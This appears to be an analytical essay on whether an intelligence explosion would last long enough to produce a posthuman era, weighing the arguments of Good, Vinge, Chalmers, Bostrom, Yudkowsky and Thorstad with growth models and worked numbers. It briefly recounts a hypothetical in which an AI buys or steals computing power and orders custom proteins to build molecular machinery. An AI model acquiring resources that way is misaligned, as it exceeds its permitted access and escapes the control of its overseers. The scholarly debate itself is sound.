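# Whether an intelligence explosion would last long enough to bring about a posthuman era

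## The argument and what it assumes about duration

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that progress becomes far faster than human researchers could make it. Many who write about it expect it to lead to a posthuman era, when minds far more capable than today's humans, whether machines or altered humans, shape the course of civilization. The word "singularity" covers both ideas, and people easily conflate them. But an explosion could begin, run for some months and stop with machines only modestly ahead of people. The argument that an explosion would lead to a posthuman era must therefore also assume that the rapid phase would advance AI far enough before something stopped it.

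The process behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build a better one still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, covering everything from people doing nearly all the work to machines doing all of it, and including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement already happens. Researchers have used AI to find better optimisation methods for training neural networks, design a faster way of multiplying matrices and write code for new AI systems. The Axios report *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines "full" recursive self-improvement more strictly, as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors with little human guidance. The industry had not reached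 that point in August 2026, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Better AI can come from more and faster chips or from better software. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm does a job with half the computation, a company's effective compute doubles with the same chips. For AI research, Ord writes this as $L = CA$, where $L$ is the amount of AI labour, $C$ the computing power and $A$ the software's efficiency. Doubling $A$ doubles the research workforce without new chips, and the larger workforce can look for further improvements in $A$. (Ord points out that this is strictly a labour explosion, because the number of workers grows but each is only as clever as before.) Improved software can also be used in research almost at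 once, whereas new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore concentrates on an explosion driven by software alone.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's era

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and dates a first sketch by the statistician I. J. Good to 1959. Good (1965) set out the version that people still quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those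 machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and that the explosion would transform society in ways nobody could imagine. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but they do not specify how much better it will be or how long the design will take. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the second gains 5, the third 2.5, and so on forever, each gain half the last. Every machine outdoes its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too fast, and the steps must come quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but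 the premises he stated do not justify that certainty.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would then be fast by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt by natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would gain a comparable advantage over humans, and would go on to create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge wrote that "We will be in the Post-Human era" a month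 or two after the first machine wakes up, or a day or two after.

He admitted that he had only analogies for that last step. The one he named, the rise of humankind, took much longer than a month.

Vinge did consider that progress might stop. In his scenario without a singularity, engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, performance levels off early in the 2000s, and the world ends up with very powerful machines that never wake up. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. Here the levelling-off comes before the runaway and prevents it. Vinge does not work through the case where the runaway starts and then levels off. He comes closest in an aside on weak superhumanity, his term for a humanlike mind that merely runs much faster. He guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside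 time. He also had doubts about how much speed alone would achieve, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, would add up to any human insight.

Some later definitions include the missing step. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, describe a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-comparable AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. A process that stopped short of such systems would not count as an explosion under this definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, helpfully separate the claim that human-level AI will arrive from the claim that vastly superhuman AI will follow, but the second claim still combines whether an explosion starts with how far it goes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines an explosion by its speed, as an AI-driven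 acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is more useful for studying duration because it leaves the outcome open, but it also makes it easy to mistake evidence that AI progress could speed up sharply for evidence that machines would surpass all of humanity.

### What "sustained" growth requires

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) introduced a volume of essays for and against the singularity and looked for what the various accounts had in common. In every account, some quantity accelerates and a discontinuity in human history follows, but they found little else in common. Authors disagreed about whether machines or enhanced humans would become dominant, whether the event would take hours or years, and even what was growing, with candidates that included computations per second per dollar and the total output of the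 economy.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) divides a singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines and rejects, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He adds that the accelerating growth must be sustained at least until the discontinuity occurs.

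Eden and colleagues have no such clause in their definition. They do report a related argument, which they call the Argument from Acceleration. It holds that technological progress has long been accelerating; that there are good reasons to think the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades; that if it does, it will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies; and that the transformation is therefore likely. Critics mostly attack the second premise. Theodore Modis, for example, holds that technological progress that appears to accelerate always levels off afterwards. But "several more decades" refers to the acceleration of technology in general. An intelligence explosion might be over within a year, so a claim about decades of ordinary progress doesn't establish how far the explosion would go.

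Thorstad's requirement that growth be sustained adds nothing to the hypothesis. Growth that is to cause a break in history has to continue until it has caused one, so the third part of the hypothesis already required this. The word "sustained" suggests a long time, and Thorstad himself asks how long the accelerated growth must continue, but he answers with amounts of growth. He cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings). He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A phase that covered three orders of magnitude in a week would meet the requirement as fully as one that took ten years. Thorstad's doubts about whether growth would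 go so far, the best known being that good ideas become harder to find, also concern the amount.

### Speed, duration and extent

*Speed* is the rate of progress at a given moment, most simply expressed as a multiple of the recent pace. *Duration* is how long the rapid phase lasts in calendar time. *Extent* is the total progress made during that phase, measurable in doublings, orders of magnitude or years of progress at the recent pace.

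Extent is the growth rate added up over the rapid phase. If $s(t)$ is the speed at time $t$, as a multiple of the recent pace, and the phase lasts $T$ years, then the extent in years of recent progress is

$$E = \int_0^T s(t)\,dt .$$

When the speed stays constant, total progress is speed times duration. Ten times the recent pace for four months gives 10 × 4/12, or about 3.3 years' worth of progress. Three times the recent pace for four years gives 12 years' worth. The first case looks far more like an explosion, but it produces little more than a quarter as much progress. Whether either is enough depends on how much progress a posthuman era requires. If it requires three years' worth, the four-month burst is enough, but if it requires twenty, even the four-year phase falls short.

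Small differences in years of progress become very large differences in effective compute because the growth compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute doubles every six months at the recent pace. Then 3.3 years of progress is 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100, and 12 years is 24 doublings, a factor of about 17 million.

The speed of progress would change during a real phase, and how it changes determines how much the duration matters. A two-year phase might consist of half-years that run at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the recent pace. These would yield 1, 2, 4 and 8 years' worth of progress, 15 in all. If the phase ended six months early, the total would drop to 7, because more than half of the progress comes in the last six months. If the same speeds ran in reverse order, the total would again be 15, but stopping six months early would lose only one year's worth. The total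 progress from an accelerating explosion therefore depends heavily on when it stops, while a slowing one makes most of its progress early. The opening months of an accelerating phase are also a poor guide to its total progress, since so much of it comes at the end.

Thorstad gives figures showing that the same amount of growth in intelligence can take very different lengths of time. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty. In a model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the other nine take ten and a half months.

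### Three finish lines

How much progress is enough depends on what the explosion is supposed to bring about. There are three current answers, and each requires more progress than the one before.

The lowest threshold for a posthuman era is AI that surpasses the best humans at research, particularly AI research. This threshold lies close to the start of any intelligence explosion, because AI that does research well sets off the rapid phase. AI might reach it after a modest gain in ability, or might already have passed it when the explosion begins.

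The second line is AI that surpasses the best humans at everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine is past this line from the start, because he defines it as far surpassing everyone at every intellectual activity, and the explosion only widens its lead. In current accounts, a less capable machine is enough to start the explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* treats the automation of AI research as the trigger, and systems that eclipse human experts across most domains as a possible consequence. The rapid phase must then take AI from skill at one kind of work to superiority at the rest. More effective compute may not be enough for that. Ord suspects that even an unlimited amount might leave current kinds of AI weak in fields where no algorithm can cleanly rate the quality of an answer.

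Chalmers's mouse comparison and Loosemore and Goertzel's two to three orders of magnitude both put the required level of AI well past the second line, but neither translates easily into a measurable quantity. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. "A thousand times more intelligent" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified scale. Effective compute has a scale, but a thousandfold gain in it need not be a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

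The most demanding threshold is a civilization remade by such AI, which is what "posthuman era" means. Thorstad says advocates have in mind machines that could copy every living person into digital form, as Chalmers imagines, or make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will, as Bostrom fears. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) measures this sort of change in years of technological progress, and argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of progress in just a few years. A century of progress in four years would be 25 times the usual pace. This measure covers technology at large, including weapons and the means to exploit resources beyond the Earth, rather than AI software alone, and a year's worth of progress in AI software does not automatically produce a year's worth in everything else.

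Vinge thought the passage from the first superhuman machine to the new era could take as little as a day or two, so for him the second and third lines nearly coincide. But an explosion could cross the second line and stop, and the systems it left behind could then remake civilization gradually over decades. A posthuman era could also come with no intelligence explosion at all. Eden and colleagues describe a second family of hypotheses in which people enhance their own minds and bodies, and Vinge thought this route probably easier than building superhuman AI from scratch. Reaching the third line therefore does not strictly require the rapid phase to last until civilization has changed, though the singularity argument does require that phase to produce minds capable of changing it.

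### Why every explosion ends

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve climbs ever more steeply and reaches infinity on a definite date, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives as Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now a month away, and population has not followed the curve. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, according to Thorstad, and demographers now project that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. That would be about a sevenfold rise in two centuries, or a little under three doublings.

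Some models of an intelligence explosion have a finite-time singularity, meaning that the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen. Modellers take it as a sign that their equation stops describing reality before then, because a factor the equation omits becomes dominant.

Ord lists several things that might stop an intelligence explosion. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Resources are limited too, because the solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy and expansion beyond it would be slow. Other limits may be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best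 possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of a given amount of computing. Training data omit much of what people know but never put into words. An explosion could also stall sooner because of a weakness inherited from the AI that started it. People discussing intelligence explosions often assume, without saying so, that one would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. If it can stop for any of these other reasons, two explosions might end at very different levels.

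There may be a limit on how fast AI can improve, as well as on how capable it can become. Developing a better successor to an AI system takes some minimum amount of time. If that time stops shrinking while each system still improves on the last by the same percentage, growth settles into a steady exponential. AI would still be improving very fast by today's standards, but its growth rate would no longer rise.

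It is hard to estimate the ceiling on growth from early measurements. In the textbook equation for growth that levels off, $\dot{A} = kA - kA^2/K$, the first term drives growth and the second slows it as $A$ approaches the ceiling, $K$. The second term reduces the growth rate by one percent when $A$ is a hundredth of $K$, and by half when $A$ is half of $K$. Someone measuring the early growth could therefore hardly distinguish a ceiling a hundred times above the starting point from one a million times above it, although the first allows fewer than seven doublings and the second almost twenty.

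Both sides thus agree that every explosion ends, but this does little to settle whether an intelligence explosion would last long enough to bring about a posthuman era. Ord observes that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the start, a curve that fits for only a short time may still fit over a very large range of capabilities.

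## Philosophical arguments about whether growth would be sustained

Early growth reveals little about how high the ceiling is, so the case for a long climb has to come from an argument about what each machine can build. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful version. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by AI+ one more intelligent than any human. AI++ outstrips the most intelligent human by as much as that human outstrips a mouse. He then argues:

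1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities. The timing is deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. A thirty-year climb from AI+ to AI++ would therefore confirm the argument, though few people would call it an explosion.

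For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 relies on extendible methods, which are ones that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms are extendible, but copying a brain into software isn't, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Neither premise requires growth to last, since a modest improvement on human-level AI is enough for AI+.

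Premise 3 of Chalmers's argument requires growth to continue. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some amount δ. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough steps will take the series past any given level of intelligence. Chalmers justifies each step with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one class of machines and a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase and each generation is 10 percent better than the last, 49 generations are enough, and a thousandfold increase takes 73.

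### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Structural obstacles would stop machines from becoming able to build much better machines. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. Correlation obstacles would confine the growth to one ability, so that machines kept getting better at programming but not at science. Defeaters include wars, accidents and resource shortages. Motives could also stop the growth, since governments might ban the research or an AI might see no advantage in building its own successor. Chalmers considers motives the most likely defeaters. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent such research, because doing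 so would make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first.

The proviso about defeaters weakens the argument more than it seems to. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources such as energy are limited, and he counts such shortages as defeaters. His conclusion therefore excludes by assumption one of the most common reasons why growth stops. He expects energy to suffice for many generations of AI+, but this is a separate estimate that the four steps don't support.

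### Gains that shrink

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of the structural obstacles. He replies that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10 percent. He cites Alan Turing, whose design abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but who designed a computer when the average person designs nothing important. He also argues that designers needn't improve a system through small steps that are each better than the last, because they can identify a promising design that is quite different from the current one and move directly to it. Even if gains in intelligence became small, he adds, a large increase in speed would still produce some of the same effects.

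The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, correctly pointed out that his definitions exclude this, because each gain must be at least a fixed minimum, δ. But the premise that every machine can achieve such a gain is still open to doubt. Chalmers acknowledged this, calling the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretting that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in Berkeley. If we trained a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, it could train an even better one, since teachers teach teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching.

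How much diminishing returns matter depends on how quickly they diminish. Suppose the first machine improves on its maker by 10 percent, and every later gain is smaller than the one before by a fixed proportion. The total growth, over as many generations as one likes, is then:

| Each gain compared with the one before | Total growth |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.2-fold |
| 5 percent smaller | 7-fold |
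| 2 percent smaller | 130-fold |
| 1 percent smaller | 17,000-fold |

In the last row, intelligence passes the thousandfold mark after about 124 generations, compared with 73 if the gains never shrank. So someone can accept that returns diminish and still expect AI++, but a difference of a few percentage points in how fast they diminish can be enough reason to doubt it. Turing's example is far too imprecise to show whether the gains shrink by 1 percent or 5 percent per generation.

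In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment, asking how large a return an AI gets from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrates this with a number from nuclear physics called k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. When Enrico Fermi ran the first such pile in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, but the example does show that k alone doesn't determine how far a reaction goes. Fermi's team stopped theirs deliberately, whereas in a nuclear bomb, where k is around 2.3, the core blows itself apart before most of its fuel has been used.

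In Yudkowsky's scheme, returns well below 1 produce an "intelligence fizzle". If performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, an AI that invests $w$ gets back $\log(w)$, and reinvesting that gives $\log(w + \log(w))$, which is hardly more. Returns slightly above 1 produce an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a growing world economy. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Returns far above 1 produce an explosion. To support this last case, he argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. He calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified.

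In his explosion scenario, growth continues because the AI moves from one source of improvement to another. It first takes the improvements within immediate reach, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing computing power. By the time these run out, it can predict protein structures, order custom proteins from laboratories, use them to build molecular machinery and make much faster processors. Each source of growth has to last only until the next becomes available. This is a reasonable way for growth to outlast any single method, but each transition is a further assumption. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and molecular factories haven't followed, although a narrow system like AlphaFold could not have taken the later steps by itself.

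### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom turned the problem into one about rates:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If $O$ rises in proportion to $I$ while $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential. With $O$ still proportional to $I$, growth can be faster than exponential only if $R$ falls. In Bostrom's model, $R$ falls as $1/I$, so a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by the same amount.

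His model supposes that people had been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months before it could help. If they keep up that effort, and the system at first contributes as much as they do, the number of months it takes to reach $m$ times the starting intelligence is

$$t = 18\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2m}{m+1}\right).$$

This formula yields the 7.5 months that Thorstad gives for the first doubling. A tenfold increase takes 15.5 months and a hundredfold increase takes 17.7. Any increase, however large, takes less than 18 months.

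Bostrom offers five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, its makers could quickly simplify it to run faster, or emulate other people's brains. A system that had learned from a small body of text could read the whole Library of Congress. Its owners could run it on more or better hardware. An ordinary program might be only one insight away from superintelligence. A system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement, which would then go much faster.

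Thorstad finds the first three plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them. Every new technology allows some quick improvements at first, and Bostrom himself concedes that emulations may soon meet diminishing returns. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Hardware has improved enormously for decades without producing anything like superintelligence. Thorstad says the single insight and the shift to self-improvement restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence for it. He concludes that recalcitrance might well fall for a while, but nobody has shown that it would stay low for long enough.

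If recalcitrance in Bostrom's model falls as he assumes until intelligence has grown tenfold, and then stays constant, growth becomes exponential. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 27 months, compared with 18 if recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance instead starts to rise in proportion to intelligence after the tenfold increase, reaching that level takes another 21 years. If it rises only with the square root of intelligence, the same growth takes a little under four years. Thorstad is therefore right that a temporary fall guarantees little, but recalcitrance would have to rise substantially after the fall to prevent an explosion.

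### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad's positive case against sustained growth has five parts, beginning with the burden of proof. Advocates predict that intelligence will grow exponentially or faster through many orders of magnitude, and he argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. Showing that this growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, is not enough.

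His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Developed countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. An AI might escape some human difficulties, such as keeping a vast amount of knowledge in mind, but Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, whoever works on them. He says that a slight decline would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. He is right if gains shrink by 5 percent a generation, but if they shrink by 1 percent, intelligence still grows more than ten-thousandfold.

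Thirdly, one bottleneck can slow the whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's work cannot be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. A similar bottleneck in research would limit its speed but not, by itself, how far it goes. Research at ten times the recent pace would still deliver a century's worth of progress in ten years. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around whatever holds it back. Thorstad can accept this and still doubt that such a system would find a way around every obstacle at once. Fourthly, he argues that any route to better AI will run into finite resources and the laws of physics, as the shrinking of transistors has.

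Last, Thorstad argues that growth in computing power is a poor measure of growth in intelligence, because exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. Thorstad considers that implausible and asks anyone who accepts it to explain what the figure means.

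Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's use of Turing, which Thorstad calls the observational argument. He points out that it relies on a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The objection is strong because Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold for dozens of generations in a row. Thorstad doesn't deny that the thesis has sometimes been true, but one case from the start of a field is no evidence that it would still be true many generations later.

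Thorstad also objects that the argument treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers, and the first computers couldn't design anything. Chalmers partly answers this in his own article, where he reformulates the argument without intelligence. That version requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of the same capacity. But Turing's example doesn't support this version, because his machines couldn't program, and Chalmers must show separately that an explosion in programming ability would also increase other abilities. He calls the strength of that connection an open question, though he suspects that enough other abilities would increase.

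Thorstad's most technical objection to Bostrom concerns Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Bostrom argued that if roughly constant effort had produced steady doublings, recalcitrance must have been falling as the inverse of the system's power. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. He cites an economic study which found that the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that hardware's recalcitrance has been rising.

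The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling of transistors, and a doubling adds far more transistors to a chip that already has billions than to an early one. At one doubling every two years, the count rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000, almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion follows only with his fifth reason. If each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold.

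Much of the dispute depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers warned that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails, and he asked for a measure that fits intuition. Ord's chess programs improve linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of winning, and neither measure is obviously the intuitive one. Thorstad can reasonably ask for a scale on which machines have grown exponentially more intelligent, and his opponents can just as reasonably ask why a linear rating should determine how fast machines improve each other.

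### More researchers instead of cleverer ones

A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the best case for an explosion concerns the amount of research AI can do, which avoids having to choose a scale of intelligence. If AI makes a researcher's work cheap enough, quickly enough, the total amount of research can grow faster than the problems get harder, so progress accelerates even though each improvement takes more effort than the last. The commenter accepted that this doesn't prove that any machine will be orders of magnitude cleverer than a person, but thought that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have much the same practical effect.

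Growth need not slow down just because ideas become harder to find, as the history of the transistor illustrates. Suppose that AI researchers had been available in 1971 and that their number had grown in step with transistor counts. By 2014, a doubling would have taken eighteen times as much effort, but the workforce would have been about three million times as large. The doublings would have come faster and faster, so growth would have accelerated even on a scale that counted each doubling as a single point of intelligence. Whether the returns to software research are high enough for this has to be measured. Thorstad does not infer a slowdown from harder ideas alone, and notes that several models of explosive growth already allow for diminishing research productivity.

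The calculation assumes that research increases in proportion to computing power. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), an academic paper, answers philosophical critics with a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur, and concludes that both a weak and a strong form of the singularity hypothesis deserve serious attention. A commenter on the paper disputed its assumption that the number of AI researchers rises linearly with effective compute. A million copies of one mediocre researcher may also add little new research, because they may keep having the same mediocre ideas.

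The appeal to labour also requires growth to last. In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagined that machines had nearly reached the limit of intelligence and asked what speed and numbers could still add. He thought that a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would need 27 doublings in speed, plus further growth to match the geniuses' numbers. Ten doublings would increase labour a thousandfold, which might remake many sciences but would fall far short of Chalmers's example. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

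### Accelerations in the past

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence would be somewhat weaker if growth had often accelerated for long periods. Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), describes the history of the world economy as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Under hunting and gathering, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Under farming it doubled about every 900 years, and under industry it has come to double in 15 years or less. The hunting era lasted about nine doublings, the farming era lasted seven or eight, and the industrial era had lasted a little over nine when Hanson wrote.

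These modes have lasted from a few centuries to about two million years, but each brought a similar amount of growth, between a 180-fold and a 600-fold increase. Growth also became about 150 to 250 times faster with each change of mode. If one more change followed the pattern, an economy that now doubles every fifteen years would double every three to five weeks, and nine doublings would take less than a year. Yudkowsky reports a slower forecast from Hanson's earlier work, with doubling times of between a month and a year. But three modes are a very small sample, and the last isn't over. Hunting and farming also gave way to faster modes before they reached any ceiling, so we can't tell from them how far either could have gone.

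In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted estimates of world output over about twelve thousand years with a model in which the growth rate tends to rise as the economy grows, subject to random shocks. The fitted model's median path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model omits something, such as natural resources. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than the model predicts. The commenter on *Summary* considers hyperbolic growth one of the more robust patterns in world history and doesn't find it extraordinary to suppose that it will roughly continue. That is a fair reply to Thorstad's claim about the burden of proof, but the pattern concerns economic output, and most of it comes from a time when the economy took centuries to double.

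The best-known failure is von Foerster's population curve, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, so population doubles each time the remaining years halve, and the doublings come ever closer together. For 1975 it gives about 3.5 billion people. The actual population was 4 billion, and it stayed above the curve until the 1990s. Yet the growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, at around 2 percent a year, while the formula required it to keep rising. Someone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding for some twenty-five years after growth had begun to slow. For 2020 the formula gives 26 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion.

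A reply defending Thorstad's paper, in the discussion under *Summary*, uses population to explain why growth must be sustained. It argues that population grew impressively between 1800 and 2000, but that this was hardly a break in history comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. The choice of quantity matters, because while population rose about sixfold in those two centuries, economic output rose roughly fiftyfold and most people's way of life changed beyond recognition. Hanson has suggested that cultural growth and rising test scores would lead to superintelligence without any explosion. Chalmers answered that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three hundred years, which might amount to AI+ but not to AI++.

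These cases show that accelerating growth can last for thousands of years, and that it can end while the totals still seem to fit the trend. They don't show how many doublings to expect from AI, because that depends on what sustains the feedback loop behind the growth. For much of history, more people produced more ideas and food, and more food supported more people. This loop ended when richer families chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. AI systems that do research don't have this limit, because a company can add more of them as fast as it can find chips to run them. But they may depend on something else that grows slowly, which a curve fitted to human history would not reveal. Yudkowsky therefore recommends studying how one improvement makes the next possible, and giving less weight to supposedly similar past events.

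## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Economists have a standard equation for how one improvement affects the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI software in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the software's efficiency, and $E$ is the research effort put into improving it. If the exponent $\lambda$ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Modellers set $\lambda$ lower because some researchers repeat each other's work. At 0.6, the value in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 50 percent.

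The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate, $E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as the software improves unless research effort increases. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and research effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 16 percent.

With human researchers, growth therefore stays steady only if companies keep hiring enough for $E^{\lambda}$ to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Software efficiency then doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times each time cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is called the *returns to research*, $r$.

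Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. As in Ord's equation for AI labour, $E$ then grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The growth rate rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the AI workforce keeps getting larger.

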